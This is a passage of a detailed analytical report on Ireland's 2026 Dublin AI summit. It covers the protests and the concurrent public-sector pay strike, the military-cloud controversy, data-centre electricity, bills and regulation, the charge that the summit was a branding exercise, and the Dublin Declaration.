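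Niamh Smyth, the minister for AI, had been less reassuring five days earlier, when she said in The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026) that AI would affect some people because, in various areas, "it won't take as many humans". Smyth was talking about the labour market in general and Martin about the public service, so they didn't contradict each other outright. But Smyth, who was in charge of the summit, better described what the Counter Summit was worried about.

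Asking critics to look at the positives was a weak reply. DATA had said in advance that it wasn't rejecting technology, and Callinan had said much the same for Fórsa. The critics mostly accepted that AI could be useful and wanted to know who would benefit and who would decide. The forum was a more serious answer because it at least recognised that the effects on workers needed their own discussion.

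There seems to have been no announcement by early December of who will sit on the forum or what it can decide. The forum is separate from the Cabinet committee on AI's regulation and impact. Martin was to chair that committee and was due to propose creating it to ministers the day before the summit, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). Cabinet committees are for ministers, so unions can't expect a seat on that one.

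Meanwhile, ministers were due to meet on 16 November to consider a paper on AI in public service reform, described in The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). The paper's stated aims were better services and shorter waiting times. Those aims fit Martin's promise if departments use the time AI saves to see more people, but much less well if they use it to cut posts. A forum on workplace effects would be a natural place for unions to ask how departments will use that time.

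Such a forum could address Callinan's complaint fairly easily by giving unions a part in drafting public bodies' AI strategies. DATA would be harder to satisfy because its members want a right to negotiate with their own employers, which would require the government to change the law.

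## The protest and the strike picket outside the venue

Delegates arriving at the RDS on 14 October passed protesters who had come because of the summit and strikers whose pay dispute with the government had nothing to do with AI. Delegates could easily have mistaken the two groups for one crowd.

Confusing the protest with the strike would greatly exaggerate opposition to the summit. More than 300,000 people went on strike across the country, while Carolan described the protesters outside the venue as "a cluster". Mark (2026), in *Ireland's biggest strike in 20 years hits as AI summit opens*, an item on a news-aggregation blog, mentioned the strike and the summit in the same headline. Someone who read only the headline might think that hundreds of thousands of Irish workers had walked out over AI.

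### The protesters

Casey previewed the protest for the music magazine Hot Press six days beforehand and named three of the groups that planned to attend. People Before Profit is a socialist party with members in the Oireachtas. It supports a boycott of Israel and has campaigned against new data centres. Pals for Palestine Ireland is a pro-Palestinian campaign. The third group, Your Tech = Their Deaths, uses its name to accuse technology companies of sharing the blame for killings. Casey called these "some of the groups", so others may have come too.

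Carolan saw placards about the environmental, social and military uses and effects of AI. These are separate complaints, and someone who worries about how much electricity data centres use may not share a pro-Palestinian campaigner's objection to Microsoft's military customers. Carolan also reported a complaint that the event itself lacked independent or critical voices.

The agenda supports the complaint that the summit lacked "independent" voices, since business dominated the speaking slots. Whether it lacked "critical" ones is more debatable, because delegates did hear about AI's dangers from people with some power to reduce them. According to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026), a co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots" of AI's potential for harm. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner, said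 that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust.

An executive who fears that AI will escape its makers' control is making a different criticism from a protester who objects to what AI does when it works as intended for customers such as armies and employers who monitor their staff.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the protesters. Carolan mentioned no arrests or disruption, and the programme went ahead. Delegates had to walk past the placards, and a small protest at an invitation-only event probably can't achieve much more than that.

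### The military objection

Pro-Palestinian groups took an interest in a conference about competitiveness because of the war in Gaza. Several companies with speakers at the RDS sell AI or cloud computing (storage and processing power that customers rent over the internet) to the Israeli state, and journalists have traced some of these sales to its armed forces. The best-known evidence concerns Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Carolan did not record which companies the placards named.

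Microsoft's case is the best documented. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most of the data was in the Netherlands and a smaller part was in Ireland. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the system had helped the army prepare air strikes.

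Microsoft first replied that it had no information about the kind of data the unit kept there, then ordered a review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting and that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. About a year later, he gave the morning keynote at the RDS.

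This was a partial success for campaigners. Microsoft kept other Israeli business, including its cybersecurity work, and did not accept that anyone had used its services to choose targets. In May 2025 it had said it found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines.

Irish politicians have taken up the story. In *Government energy policy serving corporations, not people*, Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, said that Microsoft's Irish data centres had powered the AI systems Israel used in Gaza until the company blocked Israel. She called this a "moral cost" of the country's data centres. She was attacking the government's energy policy, not the summit. Her claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The Guardian's reporting supports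 the campaigners' claim of an Irish link, but it placed only the smaller part of the recordings in Ireland, and Microsoft withdrew some services from one unit, not from the whole state.

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft had unlawfully processed Palestinians' personal data for the Israeli military. The commission is the lead regulator of Microsoft's compliance with the GDPR because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. Microsoft answered that its customers own their data, and that this customer had chosen to move its data out of the company's cloud in August 2025.

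The case against Google and Amazon rests mainly on Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that they won in 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Israel's finance ministry said at the time that the defence establishment would be among the users. Google has repeatedly said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In April 2024, Time magazine reported on a company document showing that Israel's defence ministry was a customer with its own entry point into Google's cloud. The document did not show what the ministry used the cloud for, so Google's denial could still be true.

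Google's denial became less reassuring in February 2025, when the company dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It had also dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus. Amazon has mostly replied that it offers its technology to customers wherever they are, which doesn't address the objection.

OpenAI's connection is less direct. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that it got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military and pointed to its rules against using its products to harm people. The report and OpenAI's denial could both be true, since the military could get the models from Microsoft without a contract with OpenAI.

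Much of the disagreement is about how far a supplier of a general-purpose service is responsible for its customers' actions. Cloud companies can reasonably point out that armies also buy electricity and lorries, and that few people picket lorry makers. They can add that they don't read customers' files, and that hospitals and banks would leave if they did. But a cloud company supplies its product continuously and can stop, unlike a lorry maker, which can't take back a lorry it has sold. Microsoft cut off the services within two months of the Guardian's report.

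The objection was also awkward for Ireland as host. Ireland recognised the state of Palestine in 2024, and Israel closed its Dublin embassy that December in protest at Irish policy. A protester could fairly have asked whether the "core values" Martin invoked at the summit applied to the speakers' military customers.

### The strike over pay

The Public Services Committee of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions called the 24-hour strike on behalf of 19 unions. Teachers, nurses, doctors, civil servants and council workers took part, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hundreds of thousands in Ireland’s largest public sector strike since 2009* (2026). The article is detailed but partisan, and its writer thought a one-day strike was far too little.

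The Irish Times' *Disruption to public services expected as more than 300,000 workers begin strike* (2026) gave the figure that most outlets used. Unions suggested to The Journal that the number of strikers could reach about 400,000. Both figures are probably rough, since they differ so widely.

The previous 30-month pay agreement expired at the end of June. It provided general increases totalling 9.25%, or about 3.7% a year, plus 1% through local bargaining. Unions wanted the government to settle pay first, but the government wanted to discuss it together with reform and productivity.

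On 6 October the government set aside €1.2 billion in its 2027 budget for public sector pay. Adrian Kane, deputy general secretary of SIPTU, one of the largest unions involved, said this would leave a pay rise of about 2.5% after pension costs and earlier commitments. Inflation was 4.1%, so Kane saw "no credible starting point" for talks, the Connaught Telegraph's *Today is a day for solidarity for workers across the economy* (2026) reported. The Irish Times put the likely rise at 3% to 3.5%, according to the World Socialist Web Site. On either estimate, public servants would lose purchasing power if inflation stayed at 4.1%.

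Peter Burke, whose department was running the summit, defended the government on the radio that morning. Wilson (2026), in *Burke says public sector must deliver 'better services' as workers strike*, quoted him as saying the strike was "absolutely not" the government's fault. Burke argued that a strike should be a last resort after serious negotiation, that the government had invited the unions to negotiate, and that any deal had to be "affordable" in the long term.

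Burke had a point about the order of events, because the unions struck before any full round of talks had failed. But the two sides were still arguing about what the talks would cover. Two days before the strike, Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure, wrote to the unions' congress that pay could be discussed "as a priority alongside other matters". That moved some way towards the unions' position but still included the other matters in the talks.

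AI might have come up among those other matters, because a government that wants more productivity from its staff will probably want them to use it. Fórsa, one of the striking unions, wanted a say in public bodies' AI plans, so some of the picketers may well have had views about the summit. But they were on strike for a pay rise, and a promise about AI would not have ended the dispute.

### Why the pickets were nearby and the summit went ahead

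Strikers picketed in Dublin, Cork, Limerick, Galway, Waterford and 100 towns and cities, according to the World Socialist Web Site. In Dublin they stood outside the criminal courts, the fire brigade and Leinster House, the parliament building. SIPTU said that more than 60,000 of its members had staffed up to 2,000 pickets, according to the Workers Revolutionary Party's *300,000 Irish public sector workers take strike action over their shrinking pay!* (2026). That would average about 30 people per SIPTU picket over the day. Other unions also held pickets.

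Carolan wrote that strikers were picketing public buildings within earshot of the summit. They were probably so close to the RDS because public servants worked nearby. Irish law encourages strikers to stay near their own workplaces, because the Industrial Relations Act 1990 protects peaceful pickets at places where their employer does business. With so many pickets, any large venue in Dublin was likely to have one nearby.

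The budget, eight days before the first strike, explains the date at least as well as the summit does. By 9 September, SIPTU, Fórsa and the nurses' union had all announced large majorities for action, and the unions planned their second strike for 21 October, a week after the summit. They may still have welcomed the timing, since foreign visitors notice a strike on the day of a flagship government event, and it embarrasses ministers more than a strike on a quiet Wednesday.

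The clash with the presidency's calendar was more serious in November. *Public sector pay talks continue ahead of strikes coinciding with EU summit* (Burne and O'Keeffe, 2026) reported on 7 November that the government hoped to avoid a strike on the day of the Dublin meeting of the European Political Community, a forum of leaders from the EU and neighbouring countries.

Five days before the AI summit, Hosford reported that industrial action would not affect it, although a government department was running the event and civil servants were going on strike. According to Mark, the organisers said they were relying on external contractors. This report is second-hand but plausible, since conferences commonly hire outside firms for staging, catering and security.

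The strike did not stop the summit, but it drew attention away from it. Schools closed, and hospitals cancelled tens of thousands of appointments. Burke was on the radio sympathising with patients on a morning that should have been a good time to talk about AI. Martin opened the summit and left after Virkkunen's speech. Carolan guessed that he went to deal with domestic politics.

Unions reached a pay agreement with the government in November and called off their strikes, according to a headline beside The University Times' article on a separate protest, *Gardaí Confrontation at Palestine Protest During EU Summit, Public Order Unit Called* (2026).

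## The objection to data centres, from the summit to the November march

Some placards outside the RDS were about AI's effect on the environment, and in Ireland debate on that subject quickly turns to electricity. Three days after the summit, The Irish Times' *A village revolts against a data centre* (2026) described residents of Kilmeaden, in County Waterford, asking who would benefit from a proposed data centre and what its downsides would be. On 7 November, about 2,000 people marched through Dublin to demand that the government stop new data centres.

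A protest in Dublin could change what happens with data centres, because Irish planners and an Irish regulator decide whether a company in San Francisco may build one in Ireland and connect it to the grid, whereas Irish voters have little influence over how that company trains its models. The subject also draws in people who have no opinion about AI but pay electricity bills. Paris Marx's announced talk at the Counter Summit was also about data centres.

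### How much electricity they use

Ireland's official statistics agency published its latest figures in July, in the CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026).

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | Share of metered electricity | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% | – |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% | +32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% | +31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% | +20% |
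| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% | +10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% | +10% |

Data centres account for about three quarters of the growth in Ireland's electricity use since 2015. All other users' consumption rose by only 8% over those ten years.

Data centres' own electricity consumption rose by 518%. The technology site TechRadar gave 360%, but that is probably the growth in their share of the country's electricity, from 5% to 23%. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* quoted TechRadar's figure and found that the evidence supported the claim that data centres use nearly a quarter of the country's electricity.

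A research project at University College Dublin (UCD) puts data centres' average share of electricity use in Europe at 1–3%, compared with 21% in Ireland in 2023 and 50% in County Dublin. The European range comes from the project's web page and is not an official EU statistic, but even if the true average were 3%, Ireland's share would have been seven times as high.

Irish customers used 32,986 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity in 2025. Data centres used 23% of this, about 7.7 terawatt-hours (TWh), and homes used 28%, about 9.2 TWh. A TWh is a thousand GWh, or a billion of the kilowatt-hours shown on household bills. Ireland has roughly two million households, so the average home used about 4,600 kilowatt-hours. Data centres therefore used as much electricity as around 1.7 million average homes, or five in every six.

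EirGrid, the national transmission grid operator, expects data centres to use 14.6 TWh by 2034, or 31% of national demand. The Labour politician Ciarán Ahern told the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, that the share could later reach 55% without constraints. These forecasts are rough. EirGrid forecast 9.4 TWh for 2025, well above the 7.7 TWh that the Central Statistics Office found, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same sites.

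### How much of the load is AI

Nobody seems to have published separate figures for AI and other computing in Irish data centres. The CSO's figures cover whole buildings, whatever their servers are used for.

The dates allow a rough estimate of AI's share of data centres' electricity use. Data centres used 5,273 GWh in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year. If the AI boom caused all the growth since then, it would account for 31% of the 2025 load, or about 7% of Ireland's electricity. The true figure could be higher, because operators may have moved existing capacity to AI, and companies used older kinds of AI before 2022. It could also be much lower, because ordinary cloud computing has kept growing.

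Ireland's data-centre problem mostly predates the current AI boom. Stop Dirty Data Centres (2026), the European campaign behind the November protests, writes of an "explosion of AI data centres", which describes future plans better than it does most of the Irish load.

### Household bills

The main evidence that data centres raise bills is *The Cost of Data Centres* (Fearon, 2026). Seán Fearon, an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, wrote it for the campaign groups Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels.

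The wholesale market takes the cheapest electricity first, and the most expensive power station needed sets the price for everyone. In Ireland that is often a gas plant. Data centres run day and night, so they increase the number of hours in which the system needs gas and households also pay the gas price. Fearon used official data on demand and wholesale prices to simulate this effect, and put the cost between 2015 and 2023 at €360 for the average household and €715 million in total.

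That averages €40 a year, but €263 of the total fell in 2021 to 2023, when gas prices soared, according to People Before Profit's *Conor Reddy Slams 'Data Centre Levy' on Soaring Household Electricity Costs*. Fearon's three scenarios for the next decade range from €295 to €644 per household, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*. That would be about €30 to €64 a year.

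The mechanism is sound, but the size of its effect is much less certain. Any estimate depends on what Ireland's power system would look like if the data centres had never been built. Without them, companies would probably have built fewer wind farms and power stations, which would have cancelled some of the saving. RTÉ's *Data centres may be leading to higher energy costs for households* reported that Fearon acknowledged the findings rested on assumptions.

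The campaigners also overstated the results. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Data centres have drained €715 million from the Irish economy* (2026) describes the money as a loss to the economy, but it was largely a transfer from households to electricity generators, including the state-owned ESB. Rosi Leonard, who leads the group's data-centre campaign, warned of another €1.6 billion over the next decade "if current policies continue", but that figure also assumes another global energy shock.

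Opposition politicians also complain about the prices data centres pay. Lynn Boylan of Sinn Féin said in Dublin People's *Government must fully publish data centre report, says Boylan* (2026) that households pay ten times as much as data centres for grid upgrades. Paul Lawless, of the small opposition party Aontú, told the Dáil that a family pays almost twice as much per unit. Steady users on high-voltage lines are cheaper to supply, so a gap like that doesn't prove a subsidy. It is still fair to ask whether data centres pay for all the grid investment they make necessary.

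Labour proposed a levy to recover the cost. On 17 June the government refused to back the motion, which also called for a moratorium, according to *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland* (Matthews, 2026). The energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, compared data centres to Germany's car industry and suggested that insulating and upgrading homes would protect families better. Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister and finance minister, had already objected to making data centres "the bogeyman", and asked what Lawless would cut if their taxes disappeared. Neither reply showed that Fearon was wrong about bills. Harris was in effect arguing that the tax revenue is worth the cost, which is a stronger argument in a state so dependent on technology firms' taxes.

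### The grid and the new connection rules

Both sides agree that the grid has been under strain. Friends of the Earth describes an "effective moratorium" on new connections from late 2021, and the industry group Digital Infrastructure Ireland used almost the same words in the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*.

That moratorium slowed growth, but data centres still used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, presumably because companies that already had connections kept filling their buildings with servers.

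The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), replaced it with new rules on 12 December 2025. The CRU's *The CRU Publishes its Decision on New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres* sets out the main requirements:

- A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the most power it may draw from the grid. This equipment must also take part in the wholesale market, so that it can help when the country is short of power.
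- It must meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional renewable projects in the Republic. Projects that have had state support don't count. Developers get a six-year "glide path" to have the renewables built and running.
- Grid operators must consider whether the particular site is in a constrained part of the network, instead of judging by broad region.

These conditions apply to centres with a connection above 10 MVA, roughly 10 megawatts, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

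A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts would use 876 GWh a year, so its owner would have to add about 700 GWh a year of new renewable electricity, as well as 100 megawatts of generation or storage. This serious requirement addresses much of the worry about shortages on the grid. It does less to ease the strain on local power lines, since a wind farm in Mayo can't relieve a full substation in Dublin.

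In January the government added a plan to locate large new energy users near renewable energy, partly in "green energy parks" (Department of Enterprise, *Government publishes Large Energy User Action Plan (LEAP)*, 2026). The regulator had asked for a state-led plan of this kind.

Friends of the Earth fears that another measure, the government's Private Wires bill, would undo some of this. In its *Data Centre Day of Action Phonebank Toolkit*, the group told supporters that the bill would let data centres build their own power lines, keep gas generators as backup and use the public grid without paying the same network charges as everyone else. This is the campaign's own summary, written to get people to ring their representatives.

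### Emissions and new gas generation

Hannah Daly, a professor at University College Cork, examined the climate objection in *Data centres in the context of Ireland's carbon budgets*, a report for Friends of the Earth. She found that data centres' demand had grown by 22.6% a year since 2015 and was matching the deployment of renewable energy. Ireland was therefore using much of the electricity from its new wind farms to run servers rather than to replace gas. The CSO's figures for 2015 to 2023 give the same growth rate, though growth has since slowed to 10%.

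Data centres' direct share of national emissions is fairly small. The Government of Ireland's *New Statement on the Role of Data Centres in Ireland's Enterprise Strategy* put it at just under 2% when data centres used about 14% of the country's electricity. Their consumption has nearly doubled since, so the share is probably between 2% and 4% now, depending on how much cleaner the grid has become. Farming, transport and heating emit more. But Ireland has legally binding carbon budgets, and it needs clean electricity for the electric cars and heat pumps that are supposed to cut emissions from transport and heating.

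The new rules still allow data centres to run on gas. A company can meet the 80% requirement over a year and still use gas on a windless January evening, and the generators it has to provide may burn gas too. During the glide path, it may not yet have all its renewables. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said that data centres' emissions would fall from 2030, RTÉ reported. That could be true if the renewables arrive on time, but emissions could still be high in some of the years before then.

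Friends of the Earth Ireland, Friends of the Irish Environment and the legal charity ClientEarth have challenged the policy in the High Court. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing The Irish Times, said the challenge focused on the 20% of electricity that need not be renewable. The court was due to consider in April whether to let the case proceed.

### Secrecy

Marchers in November repeatedly complained about a lack of transparency, according to The Irish Times' *'They are tearing communities apart'* (2026). Their best evidence concerns a government report rather than any particular data centre.

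In June, Burke's department published *The Value of Data Centres to Ireland*, a report for which it had paid the consultants KPMG €100,000. Lynn Boylan obtained the terms of reference through a freedom of information request and said they included the effect on electricity bills. The published report left this out. In August, the Irish Times' *Department of Enterprise denies trying to ‘predetermine’ conclusions of data centre study* (2026) reported that officials had sought changes to make the report present a "strong narrative" in favour of data centres beyond 2030.

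The report changed in many places between the draft and the final version, including in a passage on how to address communities' concerns about electricity and water. Burke denied suppressing anything, in The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026). Departments normally comment on drafts, and some changes may have been corrections. But the department had asked about bills and then published a report without an answer, a week after Friends of the Earth had published one. Friends of the Earth Ireland said the omissions had "fatally undermined" the case for expansion. That goes too far, since a badly handled report can still contain good arguments.

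The evidence of secrecy about individual projects is weaker. The Kildare Nationalist's *Campaigners demand review of Naas data centre land zoning* reports that more than 250 people came to a meeting in Naas, County Kildare, about two planned developments, and that the campaign's chair, Krystle Foley, was "shocked" to have only recently discovered their scale. Planning applications in Ireland are public, so this may show poor communication rather than concealment. A less dramatic example is that the CSO's electricity data has no category for data centres, although they use nearly a quarter of the country's electricity. The CSO's statisticians have to find them partly by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and looking on the internet.

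### The case for building more

In the Department of Enterprise's *The Value of Data Centres to Ireland*, the consultants KPMG estimated that data centres "underpin" €104 billion of annual economic output, €14.6 billion in employment taxes and 876,000 jobs across six sectors. Those jobs are 32% of the country's total.

"Underpin" is a broad term that can include a bank clerk's job because it depends on computers, even though the bank could rent some of them in Frankfurt. KPMG estimated that building and running data centres contributed €2.2 billion, 19,500 jobs and €280 million in tax in 2024, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Friends of the Earth uses a figure of 3,300 direct jobs. None of these numbers is necessarily wrong, but the figure for jobs "underpinned" is 265 times the figure for direct jobs, so each side can choose one that suits it.

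A better number for judging a moratorium is KPMG's estimate that limiting development would lose Ireland up to 94,000 jobs, and €1.6 billion a year in employment taxes by 2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*. That would be a large loss in return for saving the average household €30 to €64 a year. But the estimate is a forecast of how companies would react, and KPMG admits that its report is not a full cost-benefit analysis, as an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) pointed out in June. Some companies would surely invest elsewhere if they couldn't build in Ireland. Others have large offices in Dublin for reasons of tax, language and staff, and may well keep them even if they put their new servers in another country.

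Under its AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. This goal was part of the background to the Dublin summit and its infrastructure strand. AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans* treats Ireland as a test case for that expansion.

Tripling in that time means growing by 17% to 25% a year, about as fast as Irish data centres' electricity use grew between 2015 and 2023. Capacity isn't the same as consumption, but the comparison suggests other countries could soon have similar arguments. They would start from a much lower level, though. If data centres use 1–3% of Europe's electricity, tripling would bring their share to 3–9%, still far below Ireland's 23%. The target is also for the EU as a whole, so the Commission could meet it without any new data centres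 in Dublin.

### The march of 7 November

Friends of the Earth Ireland organised the march from the Garden of Remembrance to the Dáil. Community groups that face large developments walked at the front. Friends of the Earth estimated the crowd at about 2,000 in a statement printed in the Westmeath Examiner's *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026).

The Irish Times called it the first national protest against data centres. Friends of the Earth had held a smaller protest at the Dáil in autumn 2025, backed by the Irish Congress of Trade Unions and groups around the country (Dublin People, *Dáil protest over data centres as families face soaring bills*, 2025). That rally was about energy costs more broadly, and the campaign called for every household to be guaranteed a minimum amount of energy at an affordable price.

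The march was timed to coincide with a Europe-wide day of action. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026) listed Dublin as one of 80 events in 16 countries, and the day before the march The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026) put the total at almost 100. The European organisers wanted construction to pause until the public had decided democratically what AI and data centres should be for. Their reasons included energy and water use, surveillance, war, and chatbots' effects on mental health.

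In Dublin, Leonard focused mostly on bills, the grid and the climate, according to *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (Conlon, 2026). She asked the government to halt new data centres, put firm limits on the expansion of existing ones, and have the risks to energy and water independently assessed.

The organisers do not seem to have linked the march to the summit. Hot Press gave its preview, *Major protest to take place in Dublin* (Casey, 2026), an "international-ai-summit" tag, but the magazine chose that tag, not the campaign. Some supporters of the two protests did share demands. People Before Profit, one of the groups behind the October protest, also wants a moratorium, but it had called for one long before the summit. Friends of the Earth made the same demand in September, in The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion ‘a runaway train taking Ireland away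 from climate targets’* (2026). An older protest connected AI and data centres more closely. In November 2024, according to Extinction Rebellion Ireland's *Data centres*, activists interrupted a data-centre conference at the RDS with chants about AI and Palestinian deaths, and also demanded a moratorium.

Ministers do not seem to have answered the marchers directly, so the June refusal remained the government's position. In a September editorial, The Irish Times (2026) had described "a rift between voters and Government" on data centres and called on the opposition and civil society to scrutinise the policy more rigorously.

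Even if the government changed its mind, a ban on new data centres alone would do less than many marchers probably hoped. EirGrid's forecast of 31% by 2034 includes only demand that companies already have contracts for. To keep the share near today's 23%, the government would also have to limit centres that are already connected or have a contract to connect, which was Leonard's second demand, and the owners of those centres would very likely go to court.

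## The charge that the summit was a branding exercise

Campaigners against data centres feared what the government's AI plans would do to the country. On the evening of the summit, Carolan raised a milder doubt about whether the event had much to do with plans at all. In her headline she called it a "Big AI Branding Bash", and her dispatch is the main source for that charge and for what the day looked like from inside.

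Liz Carolan is a fellow at Tech Policy Press and the founder of Digital Action, an international campaign group. She is also an adviser and advocate with a particular interest in corporate accountability. Because she has a point of view, what she wrote about the government's motives calls for more care than her account of the smoke machines, which her advocacy gives no reason to doubt.

### What Carolan saw at the RDS

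Past security, Carolan found officials, executives and "a select handful of journalists" drinking coffee among robots, Meta's smart glasses, racks of quantum computing equipment and tote bags with company logos. The attendees roughly matched the audience of "senior policymakers, global business leaders, investors and media" that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment had offered exhibitors in June.

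In the main hall, seats surrounded the stage. The lights were low, and smoke machines stood between oversized screens. Carolan called the room "panopticon-like", after the prison design in which a guard in the middle can watch every cell, though at the RDS the audience watched the people in the middle.

Early in the morning, dancers performed what she described as a "Riverdance-style" routine, with flashing lights, live drumming and a soundtrack that included U2 and Stevie Nicks. The headline has just "Riverdance", so a reader could easily think the show itself had come to the RDS. The style does suit her argument, because Riverdance began as the interval act when Dublin hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 1994 and has advertised Ireland abroad ever since. The routine did not move this audience, who were mostly middle-aged policy professionals in "muted suits and sensible footwear".

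None of this is strong evidence about the purpose of the event. Many conferences use lights and music to wake people up, and a government could still sign a serious agreement after a dance routine.

Irish political figures introduced speakers throughout the morning, and Niamh Smyth, the minister for AI, introduced Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. This is slightly stronger evidence for the charge. Introducing a guest is ordinary politeness, but it made her a host to the company when she could have been questioning it. Micheál Martin's early departure, after Henna Virkkunen's speech, is harder to interpret. He may have seen the summit as a photo opportunity, or he may have left to deal with a national strike.

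### Virkkunen's use of "Digging"

Virkkunen set out her vision of Europe as the "AI continent" and finished by citing "Digging", a poem by the Irish Nobel laureate Seamus Heaney. In it, Heaney compares his pen to the spades his father used to dig potatoes and his grandfather used to cut turf. Virkkunen told the audience that every generation needs its tools and that this generation's will be AI.

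Carolan objected that the commissioner had left out the poem's deeper themes. She reads it as being about Ireland's history of struggle between labour, art and violence, and pointed out that the pen rests in the poet's hand "snug as a gun".

Virkkunen's reading has some basis, since the poem ends with a son choosing a different tool from his father's, and the gun appears only at the start. A bigger difficulty for her comparison is that the poem admires skilled work done by hand, and AI can now write too. Someone who had spent the previous weekend at the Counter Summit might have wondered whether AI was supposed to help the poet write or to replace him.

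Carolan returned to the poem in her last sentence, writing that the government wanted the country to look innovative and "far removed from the 'potato drills'" of Heaney's forefathers. This is a neat criticism of the summit, but it depends on a quotation that a Finnish commissioner chose, presumably as a compliment to her hosts.

### Who made the charge

Carolan wrote that the Irish government would "likely be happy that it achieved its main goal", and that multiple attendees had told Tech Policy Press they surmised this goal was "mostly a national branding exercise". She did not name the attendees or say how many there were or whom they worked for. No minister or official had told her that branding was the goal. Carolan largely adopted the attendees' guess, and the headline omitted that it was a guess.

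Their opinion still deserves some weight, because they were invited delegates rather than protesters, and most people invited to a flagship event have no particular reason to criticise it. But a delegate in the audience knows little more about a government's motives than anyone who has read the agenda.

The government's own description is better evidence. Carolan reported that Ireland billed the summit as a showcase of innovation, and Smyth had spoken in March of making the country a premier destination for technology. Promoting Ireland was openly one of the summit's purposes, so the only real dispute is whether the summit was "mostly" for that, as the attendees said.

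Four days later, in *Who was the Government AI conference actually for?* (2026), an opinion piece for the Irish Examiner, Carolan argued that Ireland's strategy of attracting foreign investment had become "a pair of golden handcuffs", rewards so generous that the recipient cannot afford to leave. She saw this in the government's "deference to Big Tech". This complaint is more serious than the charge of a branding exercise, which at worst wastes time and money, because a government may be unable to regulate companies it depends on. In November, in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (2026), Carolan recalled the October event for its industry speakers and lack of civil society organisations, but did not mention the smoke machines.

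### What the summit cost

Sinéad Gibney's parliamentary question of 29 September produced the only public figure for the summit's cost, €341,000 from the state's budget for the Council presidency. The day included two rounds of security and a dance troupe, so about €227 for each of the 1,500 projected attendees is not extravagant.

The €341,000 does not include contributions from two other state agencies, and the government did not disclose how much they gave. They were probably IDA Ireland and Enterprise Ireland, the two agencies the department had named as partners in planning the programme. There seems to have been no further disclosure by early December. The €341,000 was also allocated before the event, so the final bill could be higher or lower.

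The missing amounts matter to the branding charge as well as to the accounts. IDA Ireland's job is to promote the country, so if it paid for half of the summit, it would be hard to argue that promotion was a side benefit. The charge would be weaker if it paid only for minor items such as banners.

### What the Dublin Declaration commits anyone to

An event can change what people think of a country and also launch policy, so the sensible way to test the charge is to look at what the government launched that day. Policy changes what somebody must do, may do or gets money to do, and an outsider can usually check later whether it happened. Carolan listed a declaration, a start-up incubator and a Cabinet committee on AI, and Martin also announced the forum on AI at work.

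The declaration's full title is the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. In *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, a podcast page on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, Kitson (2026) counted six points of agreement in the declaration and predicted that people would remember the summit only for this document. The podcast's title is a fair joke about how hard it would be to disagree with a declaration in favour of trustworthy and safe AI.

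The part on sovereignty has more content. "Sovereign" AI usually means AI that a country or continent can run without depending on foreign companies or governments. The signatories pledged to cut critical dependencies and help organisations in Europe keep "effective control" of their data, knowledge and what they can do with AI, as the columnist Marie Boran (2026) reported in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*.

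Smyth signed for Ireland. Italy and Spain, the EU's third and fourth largest economies, did not sign, and the document gives no reason. The declaration is about Europe building up its own AI, and both countries host some of the "AI factories" that Virkkunen praised in her speech, which are EU-backed centres built around supercomputers. The two governments may have had objections, or they may simply have had no minister in Dublin that day.

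The declaration does not appear to be binding. Ministers cannot make EU law by signing a document at a conference. The pledges that Boran quoted contain no date, amount or penalty, so a government could say it had reduced a dependency after moving one office's email to a European supplier.

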